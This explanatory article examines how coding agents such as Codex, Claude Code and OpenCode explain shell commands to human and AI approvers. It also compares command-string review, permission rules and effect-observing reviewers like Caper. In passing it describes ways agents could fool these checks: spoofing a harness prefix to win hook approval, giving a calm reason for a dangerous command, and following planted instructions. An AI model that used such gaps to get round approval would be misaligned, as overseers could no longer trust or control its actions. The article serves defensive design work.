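OpenAI's alignment blog gives an illustrative snapshot of internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 crossed its boundary. At that ratio, about one action in 14 would need a reason. OpenAI warns that the ratio depends on the task and the sandbox settings. The snapshot also counts actions in general, not just shell commands.

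Whether a command has to leave the sandbox is only a rough guide to whether it needs an explanation. The default sandbox blocks writes to a few places inside the project folder, including `.git`, where git keeps the project's history. So `git commit`, which is easy to undo, needs permission to leave the sandbox and comes with a reason. But a script that overwrites the user's uncommitted source files can run inside the sandbox without a reason, and git may have no copy to restore.

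Two exceptions narrow this gap. One is the instruction to ask before taking a destructive action that the user didn't request. This works only if the model recognises the action as destructive, so it won't ask before deleting the user's only copy of some files if it has mistaken them for a build folder. In the two-value version of the schema, the field the model uses to ask also lifts the sandbox, so an approved `rm` runs with fewer limits than one the model runs without asking.

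The other exception is in the harness. According to *How do permissions work in Codex?*, Codex flags some commands as potentially dangerous, including `rm` and destructive git commands, and prompts for them under every policy except `never`. Because the harness starts these reviews, the model may not have written a justification, and the user may see only the command. These are the Codex prompts closest to whole-command review.

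Users who choose full-access mode lose the model's stated reasons for its commands along with the sandbox. In the August 2025 version, the model's entire instruction for the shell tool in that mode was that it runs a command and returns the output, with no mention of a justification.

### Three kinds of reason

The word "justification" has a second meaning in Codex, and the prompt's "Reason:" line has a second possible author.

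| Text | Who writes it | When | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's justification | The model | With the command | Why this command should run, or run outside the sandbox |
| Rule justification | A user or administrator | Before any matching command | Why the rule exists |
| Retry reason | The harness | After an attempt in the sandbox fails | Why it is asking about the command again |

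A Codex rule matches the beginning of a command and allows the command, prompts the user for approval or forbids it. The person who writes the rule can attach a justification. An example in OpenAI's *Rules* documentation prompts for approval before a command that views pull requests, with the justification "Viewing PRs is allowed with approval". Codex may show this text in the approval prompt or in the message that rejects a command.

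*feat: add justification arg to prefix_rule()* (Bolin, 2026, #8751) adds this argument because a generic rejection makes it hard for the model or the user to understand what went wrong and what to do instead. A team that wants identical packages on every machine could forbid `npm install` with the justification "Use `npm ci` instead", and the model could then propose `npm ci`. Unlike the agent's justification, this one is a person's explanation of a policy to the agent.

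A rule justification deserves a different kind of trust. Its author wasn't trying to get a particular command approved, and an agent in the sandbox can't easily change it, because Codex makes an existing `.codex` folder, which holds the project's rules, read-only. But the author also knew nothing about the current command. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) shows one of the company's own rules, which allows several commands for inspecting a computing cluster with the justification "Allows Kubernetes resource inspection for debugging." This explains why the rule exists, but not whether the agent now running one of those commands is debugging.

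The retry reason is easier to confuse with the agent's text. In #6492, the harness shows its own retry reason after the label "Reason:" if there is one, and otherwise shows the agent's justification after the same label, so the user can't tell from the label who wrote the sentence.

The approval policy usually determines whether the user reads a reason written by the agent or by the harness. In *fix: approval issue* (#5525), the harness by default doesn't ask to retry outside the sandbox under `on-request`, though it can still do so for file edits. Shell users on the standard preset therefore normally read the agent's words. Under `on-failure`, the harness does ask to retry but rejects the model's own escalation requests, so users normally read text written by the harness. Few users are likely to know this, and later versions may behave differently.

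### What other programs receive

Codex also runs inside other programs, such as its extension for the VS Code editor. These clients build their own approval prompts from the data Codex sends. According to OpenAI's documentation, a client first receives the pending command and its working directory, then an approval request with an optional `reason`. The client sends back a decision, and Codex then reports whether the command completed, failed or was declined. The client controls what the user sees, so it could show the reason in large type and collapse the command, or leave the reason out.

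Companies can also have a script run when Codex is about to ask for approval. Abhinav added this hook on 17 April 2026 in *Add PermissionRequest hooks support* (#17563). The script can allow the command, deny it, or make no decision, in which case the normal prompt appears. Users had asked for the hook so that they could play a sound when Codex needed attention, decide requests automatically, or send them to an outside interface.

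For the `npm install` request, the core of what the hook receives would look like this:

```json
{
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": {
    "command": "npm install",
    "description": "npm needs network access to download the project's packages."
  }
}
```

The agent's justification appears in a field called `description`. Claude Code has a field with the same name but a different purpose, so anyone who reuses a Claude Code script should check how the script uses the field. In one of Abhinav's examples, for `rm -f /tmp/example`, the field is missing. In another, for a network request, it contains `network-access` followed by the address, which the harness wrote rather than the agent.

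A script that approves anything whose `description` begins with `network-access` would be a serious mistake, because an agent can write those words in its justification for an ordinary shell command and the script would treat them as the harness's own. Rules based only on the command avoid this problem. A script that needs the user's request can read it from the session transcript, whose location Codex passes to the hook.

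### Reading the reason afterwards

Once the command has run, the reason is harder to find than the command. According to OpenOxide, the terminal adds a line to the conversation such as "You approved codex to run …", which it builds from the command and the decision but not the reason. The finished record that clients receive has the command, directory, output and exit code, but no field for the reason.

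The session log that Codex keeps on disk is probably the best place to look for the reason given for a past command. The reason is part of the model's tool call, so a log that records the full call should include it, unless the user has turned off saved history. Companies can also export events to their own monitoring systems, though this is off by default. OpenAI's list of typical events includes whether a command was approved and whether a setting or a user decided it, but doesn't mention the reason. A company that wants to keep the reasons would need to test whether its export contains them.

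OpenAI's security team uses this kind of record to investigate alerts about Codex. OpenAI says ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed, but investigators still have to work out why. When an alert flags unusual behaviour by Codex, an AI triage agent reviews the user's original request, the tool activity, the approval decisions and the results. It passes its analysis to people, who separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real problems. OpenAI doesn't say whether the triage agent uses the justifications, or how often its analysis is right.

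Suppose an alert reports that `npm install` ran outside the sandbox and that one of the packages then read the user's cloud credentials. The logged reason, "npm needs network access to download the project's packages", would show what the user was told when approving the command. It would be evidence that the user agreed only to a download, but it wouldn't explain why the agent chose that package.

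To find out what prompted a request, an investigator would have to go back through what the agent had read. The wording of the justification can help with the search, because an agent that has followed planted instructions may repeat the attacker's pretext. If the justification said a package was "required for licence validation", the investigator could search for that phrase in the project's files and the pages the agent had opened. But if the agent edited the project's list of packages earlier in the session, the log has no justification for that edit, because it was made inside the sandbox.

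## How do Claude Code and other command-line agents describe their commands?

Codex's model normally writes a justification only for commands it is trying to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's model runs shell commands through the Bash tool, which has a description field, so any of these commands can have a description. Unlike a justification, a description such as "Run the test suite" explains what the command does, and the user has to work out the agent's reason for running it.

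OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a field with the same name. Its developers made the field required, and some users then found that their agent couldn't run any commands.

### Claude Code's description

Claude writes the description alongside other fields that affect how the command runs. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude can ask for a longer time limit than the standard two minutes, normally up to ten, or start the command in the background and keep working. If Claude sets the time limit too low, the command runs past it and Claude Code moves it to the background, so the mistake is visible. A wrong description doesn't affect the run, so Claude won't see the error in the output.

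Anthropic's examples are the best public guide to how Claude should describe its commands, because no published copy of the current instruction has been found. The examples are short phrases such as "Run test suite", which name the task but not its purpose or risks.

How much can a phrase like that tell a reviewer? Consider a command that appears in Anthropic's permissions documentation:

```
find . -name '*.tmp' -delete
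```

An agent might plausibly describe the command as "Delete temporary files" (the wording is invented). This helps someone who doesn't know `find`, because `find` sounds harmless and the deletion is in the last word of the command. But the description leaves out that the command searches every folder below the current one and selects files by the ending of their names, whether or not anyone still needs them.

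The description also leaves out which folder the search starts in, and so does the command. The dot means the current directory, and in Claude Code's main session a change of directory carries over from one command to the next, as long as the new directory is inside the project or another folder the user has added. The same command with the same description could therefore clear out a build folder once and a folder of source files later. Anthropic's example of a prompt doesn't show the directory, although a hook receives it.

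A user in Manual mode may see this prompt often. Anthropic excludes `find` commands that delete files from broad allow rules, so a rule for `find *` doesn't cover this one. An exact rule doesn't work either, because Claude Code treats the asterisk in `*.tmp` as a wildcard. The user has to approve the command each time or write a hook that approves it.

### Using the description in a rule

The description is optional, and a permission rule can't make it compulsory. Deny and ask rules can match the value of a field, so by Anthropic's account of the syntax, this ask rule should force a prompt whenever the description begins with "Delete":

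```
Bash(description:Delete *)
```

The rule would match "Delete temporary files" but not "Clean up temporary files", which could describe the same command. It also wouldn't match a call without a description, because a rule never matches a field the model left out. Even `Bash(description:*)`, which matches every description, would prompt only for commands that Claude described.

Such a rule is therefore a poor safeguard, though it might occasionally stop an overeager agent that describes its plans candidly. An ask rule for the command itself is better, because changing the description won't get around it. (That rule has to use the ordinary syntax, because a compound command could slip past one that matched the `command` field.)

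A hook can require a description by blocking any call in which the field is missing or empty, but it can't easily check whether the description is useful. If Claude responded to the block by writing "Run command", the hook would have caused an extra call without adding any information.

### When a person sees the description

The approval prompt shows the description above the command, so the description's usefulness to a person depends on how often prompts appear. Prompts have become rarer. According to Anthropic, terminal and VS Code sessions have started in auto mode by default since v2.1.283. Earlier versions did so only on certain subscription plans. The auto-mode classifier doesn't receive the agent's prose, so under the default settings Claude may write a description that no reviewer reads.

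Some prompts still appear in auto mode, for example when an ask rule covers `git clean`. The user may have been paying little attention to the session until then, so the description has to make sense to someone who hasn't followed the work.

The same problem arises with subagents, separate model sessions to which Claude delegates part of a task. Since v2.1.186, a subagent working in the background can show its permission prompts in the user's main session, and each prompt names the subagent. Before that, Claude Code refused any background call that would have needed a prompt. The main conversation contains the subagent's final result but not its intermediate tool calls. If a subagent checking dependencies proposed the `find` command, "Delete temporary files" would describe the command accurately but wouldn't explain why a dependency check involves deleting anything, which the user needs to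 know more than what the command does.

### The explanation behind Ctrl+E

Until v2.1.257, the Ctrl+E explanation gave users a longer account of a command. Anthropic doesn't identify the model that wrote it.

The part of the feature's code that has become public instructed a model to explain what the command does, why "you're" running it and what could go wrong, and to rate the risk as low, medium or high. The model received the tool's name and input, and the code also had a place for messages from the conversation.

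A good explanation of the `find` command might have been that it permanently deletes every `.tmp` file in the current folder and its subfolders, and that the risk is medium because some of those files might be needed. This includes most of what "Delete temporary files" leaves out.

However, the explanation wasn't an independent check. The input to a Bash call normally includes the agent's description, so the explaining model probably received "Delete temporary files" along with the command. An explanation that matched the description might only have repeated it. Messages from the conversation would have helped the model infer the command's purpose, but they could also have contained the misunderstanding or planted instruction that led to the command.

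The "why" was the least reliable part. The instruction was worded as if the explaining model had chosen the command, but an earlier call had chosen it. That model could infer a likely purpose from the conversation, but it had no access to the actual cause. Its explanation of the flags was more reliable, because what `-delete` does to the matching files doesn't depend on why the command was chosen.

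The explanation required a model call and a short wait, but only when a user requested it. A user who trusted the description "Delete temporary files" had no reason to press Ctrl+E to see the explanation.

A contributor to Codex built a similar option, "Explain this command", which sent the command to the same model the agent was using. This is a rather weak check, because a model that misunderstood a flag when proposing the command could easily misunderstand it again when explaining it.

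Users of other agents have asked for something like this too. In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, requested an explanation of:

- each flag, path and other argument
- the order in which chained commands run, and what each passes to the next
- how the command relates to the agent's current task
- what success would look like, and how the command could go wrong.

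A phrase like "Delete temporary files" covers almost none of this. A Codex justification may cover the third item. The user also suggested an option to "always explain for this session", which would make the explanation more like a long description, shown whether or not the reviewer wanted it.

Only one person made the request, so it doesn't show how many users want the feature. The user wanted it because they expected to catch more mistakes, learn unfamiliar commands, and be more willing to let the agent use the terminal. That willingness could work against catching mistakes if a fluent explanation increased the user's trust in commands they still couldn't judge.

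### OpenCode's required field

In OpenCode's Bash tool, the developers tell the model to give a "clear, concise description of what this command does in 5-10 words". They include four examples:

| Command | Example description | Words |
|---|---|---|
| `ls` | Lists files in current directory | 5 |
| `git status` | Shows working tree status | 4 |
| `npm install` | Installs package dependencies | 3 |
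| `mkdir foo` | Creates directory 'foo' | 3 |

Three of the four examples are shorter than the requested minimum. This does no harm in practice, because the harness checks only that the field contains text. But the examples also teach the model only to translate the command into English. A developer learns nothing from "Creates directory 'foo'" that isn't already clear from `mkdir foo`. A translation is more useful when the command is obscure, but ten words are then less likely to be enough.

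OpenCode's harness rejected any call without a description. The model received the error "Invalid input: expected string, received undefined", and some models then repeated the mistake in an endless loop. danielcherubini (2026), in *fix: make bash tool description parameter optional* (#18392), attributed this mainly to smaller models and locally run models.

Suppose a model leaves out the description in 80% of its calls, and each attempt is independent of the last. It would need an average of five attempts (1 / 0.20) per command, and it would fail twenty times in a row only about 1% of the time. Endless loops would be rare, so a model that falls into one either omits the field almost every time or is repeating its earlier mistake. A model may well copy its own earlier calls that lack a description.

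The same requirement would add only about one extra call per hundred commands for a model that omits the field once in a hundred calls. A developer who tests only with such a model would hardly notice the problem.

Some of the bug reports that danielcherubini listed point to causes other than a model leaving out a description it was asked for. According to the title of the main one (#13146), OpenCode required the description but didn't expose the field in the tool's schema, the formal list of fields that the model receives. If so, the model had no indication that it should fill the field in. In another report, from a Windows user, the command and the description were both missing, so making the description optional wouldn't help because there would still be no command to run. Related reports describe failures in OpenCode's tools for editing and writing files. Some smaller models seem to have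 trouble producing complete tool calls in general, and requiring a description added another field that they could get wrong.

### Using the command as its own description

The proposed repair was small. danielcherubini made the field optional and added a line that uses the command wherever the description is missing:

```
const description = params.description ?? params.command
```

The instruction to write 5 to 10 words would stay, so models that follow it would behave as before. If the `find` command came without a description, OpenCode would use the command itself, `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, as the description. danielcherubini tried the change in two repositories with small and larger models and didn't see the error again. A copy of the pull request from 21 March 2026 shows no merge, and no later record of one has been found.

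Because OpenCode's fallback description is the command itself, it can't be inaccurate, and a user who reads only the description still sees what will run. This doesn't help a user who can't read shell commands, but it doesn't falsely reassure them either. Missing descriptions are easier to find later in the log from Anthropic's sample hook, which marks them "No description". With OpenCode's fallback, someone searching for them would have to look for records in which the description and the command are identical.

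The fallback's `??` operator uses the command only if the description is missing altogether, so an empty description would stay empty. An empty description would also have passed the original check, since it counts as text. The required field could therefore stop a call that had no description, but it accepted an empty, vague or false one.

This makes the required field hard to defend as a safety measure. It mostly stopped models that had trouble following the format, and their commands weren't necessarily more dangerous than those of a model that always fills in the field. A hijacked agent running on a capable model could easily supply the five to ten words.

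### How the fields compare

`npm install` shows how OpenCode and Codex differ. OpenCode's own example is "Installs package dependencies", which would help someone who doesn't know npm. The invented Codex justification in the previous section, "npm needs network access to download the project's packages", explains why the sandbox blocks the command, which an experienced developer might need to know. Neither mentions that the packages may run their own scripts during installation.

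A Codex user who sees a justification from the agent can usually infer that the command needs more access than the sandbox allows. A description in Claude Code or OpenCode doesn't indicate this, because routine commands have descriptions too.

The table compares the agents' fields and Claude Code's former explanation. It omits Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI, which may also have such a field.

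| Agent and text | What the model should write | Required? | When the model writes it | Does the approval prompt show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, `justification` | Why to run the command, or why to run it outside the sandbox | No | With an escalation request | Yes, after "Reason:" |
| Claude Code, `description` | What the command does, judging by Anthropic's examples | No | With any Bash call | Yes, above the command |
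| Claude Code, explanation (removed in v2.1.257) | What the command does, why, and the risk | No | After the user pressed Ctrl+E | Only on request |
| OpenCode, `description` | What the command does, in 5 to 10 words | Yes, as of March 2026 | With every Bash call | Unclear; the proposed change shows it only in the record of the running command |

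## What does reviewing the whole command catch and miss?

In whole-command review, the reviewer sets aside all the fields in the table above and judges the literal command.

There is a good case for reviewing the whole command, because the string is what runs and the reviewer and the shell start from the same text. A harness can log the string and compare it exactly with a rule. The agent's wording can't sway a reviewer who never reads it. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, warns that a model can give a calm reason for a dangerous command, and recommends that approval prompts show the harness's own warning before the agent's words. The Claude Code and Codex prompts described earlier put the agent's text above the command.

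String review is also fast enough to apply to every command. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that sees the command and a few facts about paths, such as where the workspace is, but not the user's request or the agent's reasoning. It parses the command and scores the program, its flags, the paths it touches and any known dangerous pattern. For example, reading a system file scores low, while adding a line to a file that runs at every login scores high. Only borderline commands go to a language model.

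On a balanced test set, the checker wrongly flagged 0.91% of harmless commands and had an F1 score of 85.64%. F1 combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If the set was half dangerous and half harmless, the checker caught about 76% of the dangerous commands. It took 2.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 17 to 460 milliseconds for the checkers based on language models. With its own language model switched off, it took 0.34 milliseconds and scored almost as well.

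In real use, dangerous commands are much rarer than in a balanced test. If 1% of commands were dangerous, as in the earlier example, just over half of this checker's alarms would be false.

### Reading a compound command

Suppose a user asks an agent to release a new version of a website, and the agent proposes:

```
rm -rf dist && ./deploy.sh "$TARGET" > deploy.log; git push origin HEAD
```

The operators divide this into three commands. `&&` runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded, while `;` runs it regardless. The script therefore runs only if the deletion succeeds, but the push happens even if the deployment fails. The reason "Deploy the site, then push the branch" would sound right but leave out that the push can follow a failed deployment. A reviewer who reads the operators can ask for `&&` in both places.

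The `-r` flag makes `rm` delete a folder and everything in it, and `-f` makes it skip confirmation prompts and ignore missing files. If `dist` doesn't exist, `rm` still reports success and the script runs.

The `>` sends the script's normal output to `deploy.log`, replacing whatever the file contained, whereas `>>` would have added to the end. The redirection applies only to the script, so the output of the push still goes to the terminal.

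The targets are `dist`, `deploy.log`, and the shared repository. By convention, `dist` holds files that a build can regenerate. The push has no `--force`, so it shouldn't drop anyone's commits the way the earlier force-push did.

A careful reader can get all of this from one line, but that line doesn't show most of what could go badly wrong with this release.

The reviewer can see that `deploy.sh` will run, but not what is in it or whether the agent has just changed it, as with the `npm test` script earlier. File rules don't solve this either. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies its rules about reading and editing files to commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a script that opens files itself.

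`$TARGET` is a variable, and its value might be `staging` or `production`. The shell fills it in when the command runs.

`HEAD` refers to whichever branch is checked out, so the same push could publish the feature branch `login-form` or change `main`. The script probably also uses whichever cloud account the developer last logged in to, which could be a test account or the company's live one.

Some effects happen after the reviewer has seen the command finish without trouble. The push may start a CI job that redeploys the site, and the script may install a scheduled task that runs overnight.

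A reviewer can look some of this up by opening the script, printing the variable and checking the current branch in git. This goes beyond reviewing the command string, and it has limits, because scripts call other scripts and compiled programs are impractical to read.

Anthropic's AI reviewer now receives some facts that the text of a command may not show. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer receives the repository's git status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard uncommitted work. It also checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination.

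### Why a checker must read exactly what the shell reads

A person who finds a command confusing can refuse it. A program that misreads a command may approve it without any sign of trouble.

Joshi describes a general form of this failure. A harness let a short list of harmless commands run without asking. To recognise them, it used code that was written to find a command's name, not to prove what the shell would do. That code sometimes split a command into words differently from the shell, so the harness could approve a command as harmless when the shell would run a different one.

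Under Joshi's rule, the harness must ask for approval before running a command unless the checker interprets every character exactly as every supported shell would.

This standard is too strict for refusing commands. A crude check that raises an alarm whenever the letters `rm` appear will flag a search for "rm" in a manual, but that only causes an unnecessary prompt. A command without those letters isn't necessarily safe to approve, because many other commands delete files. Joshi therefore suggests two readings, a strict one for approving and a broad one for refusing.

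"Every supported shell" is a demanding condition because one string can mean different things in different shells. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) explains that most shells share a core defined by the POSIX standard, but each typically adds its own variants and extensions. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) describes even the standard shell as "not well understood" and gives a precise, executable definition of the language, with the state of the operating system as a separate input. A perfect reading of the release command would establish that the shell starts `deploy.sh` with the value of `$TARGET`, but the reader would still need the contents of the file and the value to know what the command would do.

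Codex and Claude Code both ask for approval when they can't reliably parse a command, though their criteria differ. According to OpenAI, Codex splits a compound command only if it consists of plain words joined by a few operators. The release command contains a variable and a redirection, so Codex would treat it as one unit, and a rule that allows `git push` would not permit it.

Claude Code analyses more of the syntax. It would split the line into three commands and run it without a prompt only if each command qualified on its own. It would also check `deploy.log` as if the agent were editing that file directly. Anthropic says that commands Claude Code can't fully parse don't count as read-only, and that any command longer than 10,000 characters triggers a prompt.

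Strict reading produces more prompts for odd but harmless commands. Joshi notes that a harness that prompts for every redirection "trains people to click yes". Letting a few harmless forms run without a prompt fixes this, but each exception is another chance to misread a command. Joshi recommends testing every approved form against many near-identical variants to check that none of them runs without a prompt.

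The rule is a reasoned requirement, but meeting it is still an unsolved problem. Joshi drew it mostly from building one desktop harness, which failed the rule by Joshi's own assessment. Anthropic similarly warns that its command rules match the text the agent writes and are not a security boundary around a program. It recommends the sandbox for limits that don't depend on that text.

### Allow rules make one judgement permanent

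A stated reason covers one request, but a saved allow rule covers every later match, with no new reason and usually no new review.

A saved rule can also leave out the rest of the command the user reviewed. When a user permanently approves a compound command in Claude Code, the harness saves separate rules for the parts that needed approval, up to five at a time. If a user saves a rule for `git push origin HEAD` after seeing it as the last step of a release, the push can later run without a prompt on its own or after a different command.

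Even a rule that matches only that exact string fixes very little, because the same command would publish `login-form` today and `main` next week if `main` were checked out then. A rule for `./deploy.sh "$TARGET"` would have the same problem, because the agent could change the script or the variable without changing the string.

A Codex allow rule lets matching commands run outside the sandbox. Codex may propose such a rule when it asks for escalation, so the user has to judge how broad the rule is as well as the request itself. OpenAI tells users to review the suggested prefix carefully. Joshi would be stricter, letting a command run outside the sandbox under a saved permission only if it is byte-for-byte identical to the approved one. This leads to more prompts, because changing a single argument requires a new approval.

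Many users have set rules that allow commands in advance. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a Bash allow rule by hand. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had broad rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, and it describes the interpreter rules as essentially the same in practice as allowing everything.

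It isn't clear what the 5% and 43% are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, users with a rule that allowed almost anything make up 48 of the 49.5 percentage points, and few users had only narrow rules. If they are shares of the users who had made a rule, about 24% of active users had one that broad. Either way, string review of most commands had stopped for a large group of users. Anthropic also reports growth of roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

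An interpreter rule such as `python *` is broad because an interpreter runs whatever script it receives. The rule matches a command that runs a script to print a date and one that runs a script to upload the user's files. It places no limit on what the script does, even though naming the interpreter makes the rule look specific.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with the word `python`. The paper gives no percentage. One configuration file allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in a mode that removes the usual restrictions.

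Trębacz and colleagues attribute such rules to the friction of frequent approvals. This is plausible because a narrow rule often doesn't help. An agent writes a slightly different Python command each time, so an exact rule may never match again, and a user who wants the prompts to stop ends up allowing `python *`.

Claude Code's auto mode sets aside allow rules that would permit arbitrary code, so those commands go to the AI reviewer. The rules stay in the settings file and take effect again if the user switches to another mode.

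### Observing what the command does

Reading a command more carefully can't reveal what is in a script it calls. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead gave the reviewer the raw command and a report of what happened when the command ran in isolation.

One example is `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and rebuilds a project. What `make clean` deletes depends on the project's Makefile. In one workspace it deletes only the `build` folder, and in another it deletes the source code and the git history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which of these will happen.

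Their system, Caper, handles each command as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with outside network access disabled, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short effects report, which lists changed files, attempted connections, output, and reads of protected files such as stored passwords. For small text files, the report shows what changed in the content.
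4. An AI reviewer compares these effects with the user's task.
5. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result and gives the agent the output, so the command doesn't have to run twice. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like a check of the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read the `.env` file and tried to contact outside addresses. The reviewer blocked the command because it went beyond a dependency check.

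The researchers tested Caper on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm, such as leaking a password. They built the second, YoloFS-Ext, from an existing set of projects. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin's tool is always a mistake.

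All the systems in this table used the same model as the agent:

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Liu and colleagues' command checker | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Three safety classifiers | 16.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its file changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | Not applicable |
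| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks. The share of tasks ending in harm isn't a false-negative rate, because a task also ends safely if the agent never tries to run the harmful command.

The command checker's performance depends heavily on where the danger is. It caught roughly three quarters of the dangerous commands in its developers' test set. On YoloFS-Ext, it blocked the harmful command in only 2% of tasks, because the danger wasn't visible in the command string.

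Blocking more commands didn't help either. One of the classifiers blocked 39% of the agent's commands on YoloFS-Ext, but it blocked the harmful command in only 8.8% of tasks, and more tasks ended in harm than with no approval.

The fairest comparison is inside Claude Code, where only the reviewer changed and the agent and reviewing model stayed the same. Using Caper instead of auto mode's reviewer reduced harm on SABER by about a third, to 10.0%, and on YoloFS-Ext by almost nine tenths, to 6.9%. But the reviewing model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto-mode figures don't show how well Anthropic's own classifier would have done.

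The YoloFS result suggests that the timing of review matters too. YoloFS relied on the agent to undo harmful changes after seeing a summary of them. Of the 36 dangerous runs where the agent undid nothing, 33 ended in harm.

### What the reviewer needed to know

The researchers also varied what the same AI reviewer received on YoloFS-Ext, which is more useful for comparing kinds of information:

| What the reviewer received | Tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
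|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When given only the command, the reviewer judged mostly by appearance. It blocked every safe twin that ran `./run.sh` or `./tool`, which look suspicious because they are unfamiliar scripts, but only 3 of the 52 that ran `make go`, which looks like a routine build command whatever it does.

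To predict the effects, a model read the files that the command referred to, up to three levels deep, roughly as a diligent reviewer would by hand. Giving the reviewer these predictions prevented most of the harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, including every compiled program, which the model couldn't read. The reviewer could usually decide when it was shown observed effects, but predicted effects left it unsure.

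None of these tests gave the reviewer the agent's stated reason as a separate input. The full version of Caper gives the reviewer the user's task, the interaction history, the command and the effects report. The history may contain text the agent wrote, so the reviewer may still see the agent's account. The version that provides only the command and the observed effects leaves that account out, and it had the lowest rate of harm.

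This doesn't show that the agent's text made the reviewer worse. The rates of 1.0% and 7.8% represent one task and eight tasks, from a single run of each, and the dialogue also included the user's request to run the tool, which may have made the tool's effects look authorised. The reviewer also needs the user's request less than usual in YoloFS-Ext, because the harm is always damage to a file unrelated to the task. Whether `rm -rf dist` is acceptable depends much more on what the user asked for.

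The results also depended on the detail in the effects report and the strength of the reviewing model. Removing the details of what had changed inside files raised harm from 7.8% to 13.7%, because an overwritten file then appeared only as a file of a different size. The effects report made a weaker reviewing model more permissive but no better at spotting damage. Wrongly blocked twins fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

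### Costs and limits of running the command first

Caper's reviewer took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, more than a thousand times as long as the command checker. It took about the same time without the effects report. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds for an approved command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. The cost per SABER task rose only from $0.017 to $0.019, partly because the median report was under one kilobyte, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record.

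On SABER, the agent also safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without any approval (57.4%). SABER has no safe twins, so we can't tell how many of Caper's blocks there were mistakes. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring after finding false alarms in it, but Caper did best under the original scoring too, with 9.0% of tasks ending in harm.

The method works best for effects that stay on the machine. For the release command, the report could show which files `deploy.sh` changed, so the reviewer wouldn't need to work out the script's logic. But restoring a snapshot can't recall data that has left the machine, which is why the researchers disabled outside network access. The push would then appear only as a failed connection. The reviewer would learn that the command tried to contact the repository, but not how the push would change the branch or what the CI job would do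 afterwards.

One run may also be misleading. A program can behave differently depending on the time, chance or its surroundings, and a malicious one might behave harmlessly if it detected the sandbox. A command can also set up something that causes damage only later. Caper's reviewer has instructions to look for this, but neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper. The report can also contain text that an attacker planted in a file or the command's output, so the reviewer has to treat the report as evidence and not follow any instructions in it.

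Caper's reviewers were all AI models, but a related idea has been popular with people. *ShellVis* (2026) is a tool that lets people try out shell scripts in a sandbox as they write them. In its user study, participants rated the sandboxing of file changes 5.0 out of 5 on average for helpfulness. One participant normally put a lot of work into "dry run" versions of scripts to get the same protection. But several said they would need to build trust in ShellVis before they felt comfortable using it, and the helpfulness ratings don't measure whether participants would have approved fewer dangerous commands.

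## Do people decide better when they are shown a reason?

Claude Code users approve almost every command the agent asks to run. Anthropic put the share at 93% in its first report on auto mode and at 97% in August 2026. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex. That may well be right, but a plan gives users much more to disagree with than a prompt for `npm test` does. A plan lays out how Claude intends to do the work, and a user can reject a safe one because they would prefer another approach.

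A careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. The AI reviewers approve nearly everything too. Auto mode's classifier blocks 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of real escalation requests at OpenAI.

If 1% of prompts are dangerous, someone who refuses all of those and about 2% of the harmless ones approves 97% overall. Someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random also approves 97% overall, but lets 97% of the dangerous ones through.

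The 97% figure also excludes commands that no longer trigger a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, in which 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%). The 64% figure has a fairly lenient threshold, since it includes anyone who often does this for just one kind of action, and all the figures are self-reports from survey volunteers.

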